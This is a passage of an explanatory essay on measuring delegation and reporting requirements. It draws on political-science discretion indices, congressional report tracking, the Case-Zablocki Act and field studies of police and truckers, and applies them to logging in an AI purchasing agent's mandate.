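With some rewording, the same method can score the instructions an operator gives an AI agent. Most of the fourteen questions carry over easily. A spending limit means the same thing for an AI agent as for an agency, and a limit on appointments could become a limit on which other agents the AI agent may start. The reporting question needs more work because it refers to regulations, which an AI agent that buys office supplies doesn't write.

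Researchers who adapted the categories to the European Union (EU) had already broadened the reporting category. According to *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning*, their version covers member states' duties to report to committees "on actions taken". For an AI agent, the question might be, "Does the mandate require a record or report of specified actions by the agent, for someone else to use?" The wording is "record or report" because the surrounding software often writes the log. The phrase "for someone else to use" excludes notes that the agent keeps only to remember what it was doing.

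Suppose the firm's mandate for its purchasing agent has ten provisions. Six of them delegate. The agent may decide what to order, when to order it, how much to buy, which approved supplier to use, whether to accept a substitute, and whether to return faulty goods. The other four cap spending at $500 a week, require the agent to consult the finance office before it signs up for regular deliveries, end its authority on 31 December, and give the delivery address. The delegation ratio is 6/10 = 0.6. The mandate contains three kinds of constraint (a spending limit, a consultation requirement and a time limit), so

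d = 0.6 × (1 − 3/14) = 0.471.

Now the manager adds a sentence to an existing provision, requiring a log of every order. That makes four kinds of constraint, and d falls to 0.6 × (1 − 4/14) = 0.429. If the manager also names an outside accountant to review the log, direct oversight becomes a fifth kind, and d falls to 0.386.

The log lowers the score by 0.043 even if nobody opens it, and the accountant lowers it by another 0.043 even if there is no log to review. But under the deterrence condition, neither has any value without the other, and an index that only counts constraints can't represent that dependence.

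The measure also ignores how strict a constraint is. A weekly cap of $5 million would count as much as one of $500. Requiring the manager's approval before each order would lower d by 0.043, the same as the log, though only the approval requirement would let someone block an order. A statute that makes an agency report and then wait thirty days before issuing a rule gets the same mark for reporting as one that lets the agency report a year later.

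The score depends partly on layout, because the coding rules normally count a new paragraph in the summary as a new provision. If the logging duty were an eleventh provision instead of an extra sentence in one of the ten, r would fall to 6/11 and d to 0.390. The same duty would then lower d by almost twice as much.

The score also depends on the list of categories. Researchers on EU law use twelve, so the logging duty would lower d from 0.45 to 0.40. Their list has no category for direct oversight, so naming the accountant would not change the score. Differences of a few hundredths between two mandates therefore mean little, at least when they come from different kinds of constraint.

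### Kinds of constraint and uses of constraint

The index records whether a type of constraint appears in a law, but not how often. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, argue that this loses much of what legislators intended.

One of their examples is an early European transport regulation that banned carriers from charging different rates for the same goods on the same route because of where the goods came from or were going. The regulation let the European Commission, the EU's executive, postpone a deadline for new transport documents, but only after consulting the Council, in which the member states' governments sit. The Commission could also penalise carriers that kept discriminating, but only after consulting the member states concerned. A coder who follows Epstein and O'Halloran would record that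 the law contains a consultation requirement. The law would have received the same mark if legislators had dropped the second consultation, even though the Commission would have had more freedom to impose penalties.

Franchino and colleagues call the usual approach the "toolbox perspective". It assumes that legislators choose from a fixed set of tools and that each tool they use applies to the whole law. The resulting measure for EU law is T/12, where T is the number of kinds of constraint present. In what they call the "design perspective", legislators attach constraints to particular provisions, as many times as they like. The corresponding measure is C/P, where C is the total number of times constraints are used and P is the number of major provisions.

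They calculated both measures for major EU laws passed between 1958 and 2016, drawing partly on the data behind *Where does implementation lie?* The correlation between the two measures was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission, but only 0.44 for constraints on national authorities, which carry out much of EU law. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the measures rose and fell together perfectly.) In the more recent of their two data sets, the correlations were lower, at 0.57 and 0.38 respectively.

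The same law can score high on one measure and low on another. Two directives on nurses and midwives set detailed rules about years of schooling and hours of training. These rules are all of one kind, rulemaking requirements, so each directive scored 1/12, or 0.08, by kinds, but between 0.36 and 0.38 by uses. A 2013 directive contained seven of the twelve kinds, which gave it 0.58, the highest score by kinds in the data. It used them only 22 times in 551 provisions, so it scored 0.04 by uses.

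Franchino and colleagues prefer counting each use of a constraint to counting the kinds of constraint a law contains. A long law is likely to contain many kinds because it has many provisions, and each kind adds 0.08 to its score, however little of the law it affects. A coder's mistake about one kind also changes the score by 0.08. Counting uses lets the score vary in smaller steps, and a mistake usually changes it less.

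For the purchasing agent, the result depends on how the firm words the duty to log.

| Mandate | Discretion index (d) | Uses of constraints per provision (C/P) |
|---|---|---|
| Three constraints, no log | 0.471 | 0.3 |
| One logging duty covering every action | 0.429 | 0.4 |
| The logging duty repeated in each of the six delegating provisions | 0.429 | 0.9 |
| One logging duty and a named outside reviewer | 0.386 | 0.5 |
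| One logging duty and the manager's approval before each order | 0.386 | 0.5 |

A single sentence that requires a log of everything the agent does under the mandate covers the same actions as six separate sentences. But counting uses gives the first version a score of 0.4 and the second 0.9, so the firm can more than double its score by repeating the requirement.

Franchino and colleagues try to estimate how much legislators *wanted* to constrain an agency, and repetition may be good evidence of that. Legislators who bargain over each provision presumably have a reason for adding a consultation requirement to some and not others. But a manager can paste the same sentence into a mandate six times without thinking about it. Gastinger and Heldt, whose work Franchino and colleagues discuss, offer a partial remedy by separating universal constraints, which affect a whole act, from specific ones,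 which are tied to particular powers. A general logging duty would be universal, so a coder could record that it covers all six powers without counting it six times.

Both ways of counting treat the last two mandates in the table the same. One names an accountant who might review the log in December, and the other requires the manager to approve every order before it goes ahead. A researcher could give approval more weight than review. Franchino and colleagues accept that constraints differ in strength but consider weighting difficult in practice. To set the weights properly, we would need to know how much each constraint changes what delegates do.

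### Policy detail instead of procedure

Another way to measure discretion is by how much of the policy a law settles. John Huber and Charles Shipan took this approach in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), using a statute's length as a rough measure of control. According to Franchino and colleagues, Huber and Shipan reasoned that the longer of two statutes on the same topic is more likely to tell the agency what to do, while the shorter one leaves it more leeway.

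An example from Epstein and O'Halloran illustrates the case for measuring detail. If Congress had written into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that benzene in the air must not exceed one part per million, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to apply that limit, and the courts would have overturned any other. A duty to report on benzene rules would have left the Secretary free to choose any limit the statute allowed. Their index does capture such detail, but through the delegation ratio, because a provision that sets the limit itself delegates nothing.

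The purchasing agent's mandate could likewise be "keep the stockroom full" or "when fewer than three boxes of paper remain, order five from the cheapest approved supplier". The second version leaves the agent almost nothing to decide about paper. Adding a log to either version doesn't change what the agent may buy, so the log would have no effect on discretion if discretion were measured only by policy detail. That may understate the log's effect if the agent expects someone to read it.

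Length is also an imperfect measure of detail. Suppose the firm adds a page to the agent's mandate listing every field the log must contain, who may see the log and how long to keep it. The mandate is now much longer, but it contains no more instructions about what to buy. If we measured only length, the agent would appear to have lost discretion. This is less of a problem when most of the extra words concern policy.

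Vannoni, Ash and Morelli measured detail more directly in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (2021), using software to analyse the grammar of American state laws. They found that the laws became more detailed after reforms that gave agencies more independence. This fits the theory that legislators write more specific instructions when they have less control over the delegate. It also suggests that legislators believe detail limits agencies, though we can't tell from this finding whether they believe the same of reporting requirements.

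### Finding reporting requirements by machine

Coding laws by hand takes so much labour that most studies cover only a few hundred. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019) used software to score all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. They trained it on 158 laws that Franchino had coded by hand. The software uses the wording of each provision to estimate whether it delegates power and whether it contains a given kind of constraint. They report that this method accurately reproduces Franchino's measures.

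Reporting requirements are hard for such software to learn because the training data contains so few of them. According to the article's supplement, only 39 of the 8,417 training provisions required member states to report, and 40 required the Commission to. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 99.5% of the time for either type but would never find a reporting requirement.

Researchers therefore look at two other numbers. Precision is the share of the provisions flagged by the program that really contain the constraint. Recall is the share of the provisions with the constraint that the program finds. The F1 score combines them:

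F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli compared their own algorithm with four standard ones, and the supplement gives the four's scores on reporting requirements. On member states' duties, the best of the four had an F1 of 0.381. Every provision it flagged was a reporting requirement, but it found fewer than a quarter of the requirements. On the Commission's duties, the best F1 was 0.364. Two of the algorithms found none of the Commission's reporting requirements yet had an accuracy of 0.995, and another found them all by flagging nearly every provision.

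Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's own classifiers, which combine many decision trees, beat all four at recognising delegation, with F1 scores of 0.754 for the Commission and 0.730 for member states. Constraints were harder to recognise. Franchino and colleagues, who took an F1 above 0.5 as acceptable, judged that only five of the sixteen constraint classifiers performed well and that eight performed poorly.

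The classifier for public hearings on the Commission's decisions was one of those that worked well, because laws nearly always describe hearings in the same words. It found every provision that the human coder had marked, and about seven in ten of those it flagged were correct. Duties to consult are harder to classify. One article of a 1962 regulation requires the Commission to consult a member state's authorities before deciding, while another requires member states to consult the Commission before acting. The two sentences share most of their words but put the duty on different bodies. A program that mainly counts words can easily confuse them, and it could make the same mistake about who must report to whom.

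Franchino and colleagues tried a program that uses grammar to identify constraints. It counts "the Commission shall inform the Member States" as a constraint because the Commission is the subject, "shall" makes the duty binding, and "inform" is a verb of information. They compared the number of constraints it found in each law with a human coder's count. For constraints on member states, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's software. For constraints on the Commission, it was 0.47, compared with 0.30. The grammar program also tended to find more constraints than the human coder.

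These figures predate researchers' use of large language models for the task, as in *Delegation Across Democracies* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2025). Better models may well find most reporting requirements. They would reduce the work of presence coding, and an operator could use them to check thousands of agents' mandates for a logging duty. But the mandate alone doesn't show whether the log exists or whether anyone has opened it.

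### Intentions and effects

There is good evidence that the discretion index as a whole measures something about what legislators want. Epstein and O'Halloran predicted that Congress would give less discretion to a president of the opposing party, whose appointees are more likely to pursue other goals. They found that discretion averaged about 0.04 lower under divided government, a considerable difference when the average law scores 0.18. They also predicted that Congress would leave more discretion in complicated policy areas, where it needs experts most, and found that it did, using the number of committee hearings as a rough measure of complexity.

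These results don't show that reporting requirements in particular constrain agencies. The index combines the delegation ratio with fourteen kinds of constraint, and it could correlate with party conflict even if reporting requirements had no effect. Legislators might require a report because they distrust an agency and then never read it, which would leave the agency as free as before.

One of Epstein and O'Halloran's main findings is that average discretion declined over the postwar period because the number of constraints rose while the delegation ratio stayed fairly constant. Whether agencies lost freedom therefore depends on whether the added constraints worked. If many of them were reports that nobody used, the index may understate how much freedom agencies had in 1990.

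The same caution applies to AI agents. A researcher who coded the mandates of a thousand agents could find out how many operators require a log and how many name someone to review it. A large gap between the two, like the gap between 55% and 7% in American statutes, would show that many operators had asked for records without arranging for anyone to read them. The coding could not show how the agents behaved or whether the logs existed, just as coding a statute gives an agency the same score whether or not it sends its report to Congress.

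## What happens to the reports owed to Congress

To check whether agencies send Congress the reports they owe, someone has to compare a list of those reports with a record of the ones that arrived. Congress has both, but neither is complete.

### Counting what agencies owe and what they send

*Reports to Be Made to Congress* (2026) lists the reports owed to Congress. The House's rules require the Clerk of the House to produce it. Each entry gives a report's subject, the law that requires it and when it is due. Some reports are due regularly, such as the Architect of the Capitol's yearly report on saving energy. Others are due only after a particular event. For instance, Congress must be told "immediately" if the post of Deputy Architect falls vacant. The list still includes a study of American participation in the Olympics that was due in July 2021.

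The record of reports sent is newer. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act requires agencies to deposit their reports with the Government Publishing Office (GPO) after sending them to Congress, and GPO puts them online. It had 500 reports by October 2024 and more than 1,000, from 90 agencies, about eighteen months later.

*Who is complying with the CMRA?*, a set of slides from July 2026, compares 3,297 required reports, or "mandates", extracted from the Clerk's list with 1,057 filings found in GPO's collection. No shared reference number connects a filing to the mandate it fulfils, so the compilers had to work out the matches themselves.

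The compilers first used a program to find filings and mandates that cited the same statute, and a language model judged the doubtful pairs. This matched only 22% of the filings, because few of the others had citations in a form the program could use. The compilers then showed the model one filing at a time, together with every mandate for that agency, and asked which mandate the filing fulfilled. They checked the answers against citations, wording and agency names. A second pass allowed matches across agencies, since the Clerk's list puts some reports under the wrong agency. The share of filings with a match rose to 62%, or 659 filings, which fulfilled 266 different mandates.

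Dividing 266 by 3,297 gives 8%, but this is not the rate at which agencies comply. Agencies began making deposits only in October 2023, so a report that Congress received in 2021 would not normally be among them. Many mandates require a report only if some event occurs. The Act also leaves out some reports, including many that older statutes direct to a committee rather than to a whole chamber. And because agencies send a report to Congress before they deposit it, a committee may have a report that GPO lacks. Dividing 1,057 by 3,297 doesn't give the compliance rate either, because an agency that deposits an annual report three years in a row makes three filings under one mandate.

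The Clerk's list is also missing reports. The compilers could not match 395 filings to any mandate on the list, though agencies had deposited them as reports Congress required. One was the Department of Education's yearly report on the condition of education, whose statute is not on the list. The program may have missed matches for some of these filings, but the compilers identified 68 separate gaps where the list omits the statute that the filing cites. They read eight of these statutes in full, and six clearly required a report to a committee.

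According to the slides, most mandates that plausibly require a deposit have nothing in the collection yet, however strictly one reads the Act. This is good evidence that the collection is incomplete, but weaker evidence about what committees receive. The compilers also found that their software could create false gaps. It initially skipped six pages of the Clerk's list that were printed at a different angle, and so missed 47 mandates, including all those for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A firm that compares its purchasing agent's log with its suppliers' invoices can avoid many of these problems by putting the same order number on both.

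### More reports than anyone can follow

The Department of Defense has more of these duties than most agencies. *A Report on Reports*, by Kenney and Smith, two officials in its legislative affairs office, describes how it handles them. Congress assigns the department more than 1,000 reports a year, and about 4,000 are active at any time. For the 2019 fiscal year, staff needed three months just to identify the 1,145 reports Congress had assigned. They had to read the legislation line by line, because the defence acts and committee reports run to at least 4,000 pages and have no index of the reports they require. The legislation also uses more than eighty terms for a report, such as "study", "certify" and "update". By contrast, when committees send the department numbered questions after a hearing, its software distributes them within 24 to 48 hours.

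Staff who find a requirement may still not know what the report must contain. Each year's defence legislation includes 150 to 300 or more amendments to existing reports, often without restating the original wording. Staff sometimes have to consult more than five acts to work out what a single report should cover.

Congress also has trouble keeping track of reports. Kenney and Smith say that it often requests reports that duplicate existing ones, because it has no complete list. At the time, the law made paper the default form of delivery, so a report might reach only a few people, and other members might not know that Congress already had the information. Kenney and Smith also quote Senator Mark Warner joking about reports that nobody has reviewed, but they don't measure how many go unread. Their office managed the reports, which gave them an interest in emphasising the burden. Still, their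 account of duplicate requests suggests that some reports don't reach the people who want them.

Congress has tried to reduce the number of reports it requires. One statute directs agencies to identify outdated or duplicative reports, but Kenney and Smith say the department's efforts to find reports to combine had "very limited results". The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 set an expiry date for many reports at once, including the president's annual explanation of why he had reported some international agreements late. That explanation ended in 2000, although the duty to report the agreements continued, so Congress lost a regular check on that reporting. An operator who wants shorter logs could make the same mistake by deleting the entries that show when the logging software was switched off.

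### Sixty days after the fact

The best-documented reporting requirement is the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which covers international agreements. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, but presidents also make binding agreements without that vote, called executive agreements. According to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020), these agreements have made up well over 90% of American international agreements since the late 1930s.

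The idea of reporting executive agreements to Congress dates from the 1950s, when the Senate twice passed bills to require it. The House never acted on the bills. A Senate committee thought that reports would keep senators informed and would also have a "salutary restraining effect" on the executive. In 1969, a Senate subcommittee began to uncover agreements on military bases and assistance that the executive had made without telling Congress.

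The 1972 Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within sixty days after it took effect, so the United States was already bound by the time anyone in Congress read it. Congress had considered requiring the texts at least sixty days before the agreements took effect, which would have given members time to object.

Congress soon found gaps and amended the Act to close them. The State Department often did not know what other agencies had signed, so in 1977 Congress gave those agencies twenty days to send their agreements to the department. In 1978 it required officials to put oral agreements in writing, partly to remove any incentive to avoid a written text. It also introduced the annual explanation of late reports, a requirement that later expired. For 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, if the department reported an agreement late,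 Congress barred spending on it until Congress received the text.

The second spending ban came after a House committee learned in 2004 that the State Department had failed to send over 600 agreements, some dating back to 1997. This casts doubt on an earlier sign of progress. The Congressional Research Service had found that only 13.5% of the agreements sent between 1993 and 1999 were late, about half the rate of the late 1970s. But that figure covers only the agreements Congress received, so any that the department never sent would not have counted as late.

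### What the cover memos showed

When the State Department reports an agreement, it attaches a one-page memo that cites the legal authority for making it. Hathaway and colleagues sued for these memos under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 of them, covering 1989 to 2017. They and a team of students spent almost two years coding the memos. They also interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers, including some who had received the reports in Congress.

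The researchers compared the memos with other collections to look for unreported agreements. The largest was HeinOnline, a commercial database that law librarian Igor Kavass had built up over many years. It contained 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo. Some of these did not need reporting, so the researchers examined a random sample of 92. About 20% were treaties that had gone to the Senate, 9% were not legally binding, and 2% only carried out the terms of other agreements. Perhaps another 20% were too minor to require reporting, though the researchers had little confidence in that estimate. After these deductions, they concluded that the department should have reported well over a thousand of the apparently missing agreements.

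Congress may have received some of the agreements whose memos are missing. A government lawyer later explained that staff had misfiled one of these memos, for a 2014 security agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. Memos for several Afghan aid agreements turned up when the office moved. Hathaway and colleagues therefore conclude that the department had either consistently underreported or wrongly certified that its search for the memos was complete. The lawyers they interviewed blamed overwork rather than concealment. At one point in the early 2000s, the department's treaty office had only two attorneys.

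The interviews give more direct evidence about readers than Warner's joke does. Couriers took printed reports to two committees, which scanned them and sent them to staff. Everyone interviewed who had reviewed the reports for Congress said there was no time to do so carefully, and none had checked whether the law cited in a memo supported the agreement. Fewer than half of the memos cited a law that clearly and expressly authorised a binding agreement, and almost a fifth cited only authorities that, in the researchers' judgement, gave no support at all. A poor citation does not mean that an agreement is unlawful, especially since treaty analysts rather than lawyers wrote most of the memos before 2014. But a committee that never checks the citation can't tell a careless memo from an unlawful agreement. The chance that a reader would recognise a violation, which the deterrence condition depends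 on, was therefore close to zero.

One congressional lawyer said that staff relied on think tanks and advocacy groups to point out problems, which is fire-alarm oversight. But these groups had little to examine, because the State Department's main public database contained only 31% of the agreements in the memos, and the public could not see the memos themselves.

The duty may still have influenced some decisions. Before making an unusual agreement, State Department lawyers sometimes called Senate staff to ask whether they had concerns. This may be the restraint the committee had hoped for in the 1950s, although it depended on personal relationships as much as on the reports. Several of the lawyers said these contacts broke down during the first Trump administration.

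### Agreements outside the duty

The 1972 Act did not cover agreements that are not legally binding. A government that breaks one violates no international law, though it may lose the other side's cooperation. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) examined more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements, gathered from public sources and from records requests to over twenty agencies. It found that American officials increasingly rely on such agreements, including for some of the most consequential decisions of recent administrations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the best-known example.

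*GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis 2026) describes nonbinding agreements as a way to circumvent the Act. Bradley and colleagues say part of their appeal is that officials have no duty to report or publish them. Officials also used them because they need no vote in Congress and are easier to leave. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that the administration had not submitted the Iran deal as a treaty because getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Committee staff had little time to read the reports, so avoiding them was probably not a strong motive on its own.

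A reporting duty that applies to only one legal form covers less of what officials do as they turn to other forms, whatever their motive. The same can happen with an AI agent's log. If the log records only orders placed through the purchasing program, and the agent starts emailing some suppliers because they reply faster that way, more and more purchases will be missing from the log even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

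### The 2022 amendment and the first audit

Congress amended the Act in December 2022, after the two law-review articles drew attention to these problems. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report every month. It must report an agreement after signing and again after it takes effect, give a "detailed description" of the legal authority, and publish most texts within 120 days. The duty now also covers nonbinding agreements likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), must review compliance every three years for nine years.

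The same three law professors assessed the first six months in Just Security's *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*. The department had reported 36 binding and 32 nonbinding agreements, which they considered a major improvement. They were less impressed by its descriptions of legal authority. For the nonbinding agreements, the department attached the same paragraph every month, which said in general terms that the president has power to conduct foreign relations. The professors thought this might satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit, though they admitted it was unclear what else Congress wanted to know.

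The first audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), examined the 311 agreements of both kinds that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. Congress learned of one November 2024 agreement about five months after officials concluded it.

| Period | Reported late | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 25% (132 of 520) | 60 days after taking effect |
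| 1981 | 27% (99 of 368) | 60 days after taking effect |
| 1993–1999 | 13.5% | 60 days after taking effect |
| 2006–2013 | About 40% | 60 days after taking effect |
| October 2023 to March 2025 | 29% (90 of 311) | End of the following month, after signing and again after taking effect |

The first four rows come from Hathaway and colleagues. The last row isn't strictly comparable, because the new deadline is usually shorter and the department can now miss it twice for the same agreement. Still, lateness has persisted for almost fifty years. The 40% figure even includes two years when Congress was withholding money from late agreements, though it doesn't show whether reporting was better in those years.

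GAO traced some of the delay to agencies that missed their own deadline, now fifteen days, for sending agreements to the State Department. Officials mentioned staff turnover, translations and signed copies that were slow to arrive by post. The department's tracking system did not record which agency had made an agreement or when the agency had submitted it. The department therefore had no routine way of knowing which agencies were late, and staff had to go through their records by hand to identify those responsible for the 90 late reports.

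GAO could not say how many agreements were never reported to Congress, because it examined only those that had been and did not search independently for others. The department could not be sure either. Each month it asked agencies for nonbinding agreements and told them to reply only if they had some, so an agency that did not reply might have had nothing to report or might have forgotten. GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm periodically that they had submitted everything or had nothing to submit. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations but declined this one, calling it unreasonable. Equivalent confirmation takes little effort for an AI agent. If the software writes "no purchases" at the end of a day without any, the manager can tell that day from one on which the logging failed.

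The outside experts on whom committee staff rely can now see far more than before, but the published material is slow to search. GAO estimated that the department had published about 86% of the texts and legal descriptions it was required to publish, but only 53% on time. The website cannot be searched by country or subject. In April 2026, someone looking for a nonbinding agreement and its legal basis might have had to open as many as 54 files and match the reference numbers by hand.

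The largest remaining gap is deliberate. Congress exempted nonbinding agreements made under the authority of the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. After the three law professors sued for its records, the Department of Defense found over 6,000 such agreements, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Hollis counts 88 nonbinding agreements among the 311 in the audit. The figures can't be compared directly, because the 6,000 may span many years and not all of them would be significant enough to report. But the professors think the department probably makes more nonbinding agreements than the rest of the government combined. In May 2026 two members introduced a bill in the House of Representatives (2026) to widen the Act again.

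The audit shows the value and limits of regular outside review. GAO found faults in the reporting process that the State Department's own records had obscured, and it will audit the process again in three years. But it published its findings fifteen months after the period it examined, and it can only recommend changes. Hollis says that compliance has worsened since March 2025, with the administration declining to post or explain many agreements. He was writing for Lawfare, which is suing the department over the missing texts. He also suggests that lateness is hard to fix because officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for the administrative work of reporting them, and because Congress has given them little incentive to report promptly apart from withholding money.

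### Reports that must come before the action

An executive agreement binds the United States even if Congress learns of it late. For a few kinds of agreement, however, Congress has made reporting a condition of taking effect. An international fishery agreement can't take effect until 120 days after the president sends the text to both chambers, not counting long adjournments. Congress also requires advance review of agreements on nuclear cooperation. Because a fishery agreement can't take effect unless it is reported, officials have a much stronger reason to report it.

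The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies the same idea to federal regulations. An agency must send each final rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and major rules must generally wait sixty days. For a limited period after receiving a rule, Congress can use a fast procedure to pass a resolution canceling it. The president may veto the resolution.

Under the Act, a rule that an agency never submits has no effect, but agencies have failed to submit many rules. GAO has compared the rules it received with those in the government's official journal, and a 2009 Congressional Research Service report counted more than 1,000 substantive rules that GAO had listed as missing over about ten years. Agencies appear to have kept applying them. The Act says that courts may not review any "omission" under it, and most courts have taken this to mean that they can't strike down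 a rule because the agency failed to report it, which makes the condition much weaker than its wording suggests. A firm can enforce a similar condition more reliably, because its payment program can reject an order that has no log entry without anyone having to sue.

An agency that fails to report a rule leaves it open to cancellation by a later Congress with different views. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a bulletin on discrimination in car loans and did not submit it to Congress, because it did not regard the bulletin as a rule. GAO decided in December 2017 that it was one. The period for the fast procedure had never started, so Congress could still use the procedure, and it cancelled the bulletin in May 2018.

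A waiting period also needs someone with the power to stop the action. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of large arms sales, usually thirty days before the government offers them, or fifteen for close allies. Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, but the president can veto it. The president can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration declared one for about $8 billion of sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers voted to block some of the sales, but the president vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

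Before 1983, Congress could often block an action by a vote of one or both chambers, without the president's signature. Hathaway and colleagues describe how the Supreme Court ended these legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*. Congress then removed the veto provisions from many statutes on international agreements but left the president's authority to make the agreements in place. In those areas, most of the control Congress had left was the requirement that agreements be reported to it.

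## Field studies of people who must record or report their actions

The record of reports owed to Congress shows how often agencies send them and whether anyone reads them, but not how agencies would have behaved without the duty to report. To learn that, researchers have to compare people who must record their actions with similar people who don't have to, or check whether behavior changes suddenly when a duty begins. They have done this with police officers, truck drivers, nurses and village officials.

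### Police officers who must give a reason

New York police officers made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011 under a policy called "stop, question and frisk", which let them briefly detain people they suspected of a crime. They recorded each stop on a form with tick boxes and short fields. They also had to write the details in a notebook, but they didn't have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered officers to submit a copy of their written reasons for each stop to a supervisor after every shift. Lawyers suing the department had asked a court for a similar change the day before, but they had sought it for ten years without success, so officers probably didn't expect the order.

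In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo used the order to test whether a reporting duty changes what officers do. He examined about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, about 3.5% of these stops produced a weapon. Mummolo estimated how much this share jumped on the day of the order, allowing for trends before and after. Crime and staffing are unlikely to have changed abruptly on the same day, so the order is the most likely cause of any jump. His main estimates of the jump range from 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how he modelled the trends.

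The hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops, while the number of weapons they found stayed about the same. Depending on the model, they made between 31 and 121 fewer weapon stops a day, though the three smallest estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Fewer stops alone would probably not have raised the hit rate, since it had barely moved when stops fell sharply in 2012. After the order, officers seem to have dropped the stops they had least reason to make.

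Officers had always had to write their reasons down, but now a supervisor received them every day. One of the six officers Mummolo interviewed said that supervisors used to look at the notebooks only after an allegation or for a court case, and now looked without either. The department had in effect moved from fire-alarm to police-patrol oversight. Another officer remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." But the order also reminded officers to write the notes, and the lawyers in the court case argued that many had not been doing so. The study therefore can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of knowing that a supervisor will see it.

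Mummolo calculated the hit rate from records that the officers wrote themselves. They could have relabelled fruitless weapon stops as stops for something else, but then other kinds of stop should have become more common and less likely to produce a weapon, and neither happened. They could also have left some stops unreported. This is riskier for officers in uniform, because a civilian can identify them in a complaint, yet the results for uniformed officers were nearly the same. However, Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* cites a 2024 press release about a monitor's report that found vast underreporting of stops. That is a reason for caution about any study based on the department's own records, although it doesn't show that omissions increased in March 2013.

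Mummolo attributes only the immediate change to the order. Officers recovered fewer weapons in later months and years, which may have been because of the order or because the department lost the court case and the city got a new police commissioner. He found no increase in homicides when the order took effect, and no evidence that it removed racial disparities in the hit rate.

Some police departments require a report when an officer points a gun at someone but doesn't fire. In *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, Jennings and Rubado (2017) compared American police agencies' policies with their rates of fatal shootings by officers, and found significantly lower rates at agencies with this requirement. In 2013, about 46% of agencies had a related rule requiring a report each time an officer drew a firearm, according to Police Magazine's *Researchers Argue Agencies Can Reduce Shootings by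 Requiring Officers to File Reports* (2017).

Agencies choose their own policies, however, so this comparison is much weaker evidence of cause than a change that follows a sudden order in one city. Jennings and Rubado call their evidence suggestive, and their interviews indicate that the agencies most committed to good practice may be the ones that adopt the rule. Such agencies may also train their officers better, and might have had fewer deaths even without the reports.

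### Records kept by a device

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Since 18 December 2017, federal law has required them to log their hours digitally in the cab, as FreightWaves explains. The Department of Transportation had predicted that electronic logging devices (ELDs) would reduce fatigue and so prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

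*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) combined millions of driver inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The findings differed for compliance with the hours rules, unsafe driving and crashes.

The researchers reported in *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) that the worst violations fell by about 36% shortly after the mandate began, and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced it strictly. The larger drop suggests that enforcement mattered as well as the device, though more drivers may also have installed one by then.

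Unsafe driving infractions rose among carriers of every size, and most among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Scott told FreightWaves that speeding tickets went up for smaller operators because the mandate had reduced their productivity and drivers had to work faster. Drivers can earn more by covering more miles, so a strict limit on hours gives them a reason to speed. Scott and colleagues explain the increase as offence displacement, a concept from criminology in which people who find one offence harder to commit turn to another.

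The effect on crashes is less certain. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reported that an early version of the study found no measurable effect on the number of crashes. The Truckers Report's *Whoops, ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents, Unsafe Driving Behavior, Says Report* gives weekly averages of 1,717 crashes before the mandate, 1,912 during three months of light enforcement and 1,703 after full enforcement began. The months of light enforcement fell mostly in winter, so bad weather may explain some of that increase. Another Heavy Duty Trucking article on the research reports an increase of 11.6% for drivers who own their trucks and 9% for carriers with two to twenty trucks. The evidence that the mandate did not reduce crashes as promised, at least at first, is stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

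Body cameras also record automatically once an officer switches them on, and they capture far more than working hours. In Washington, DC, the police department randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock compared the two groups over at least seven months in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. Officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, but the standard error was 87, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. The groups also did not differ significantly in complaints or in arrests for disorderly conduct.

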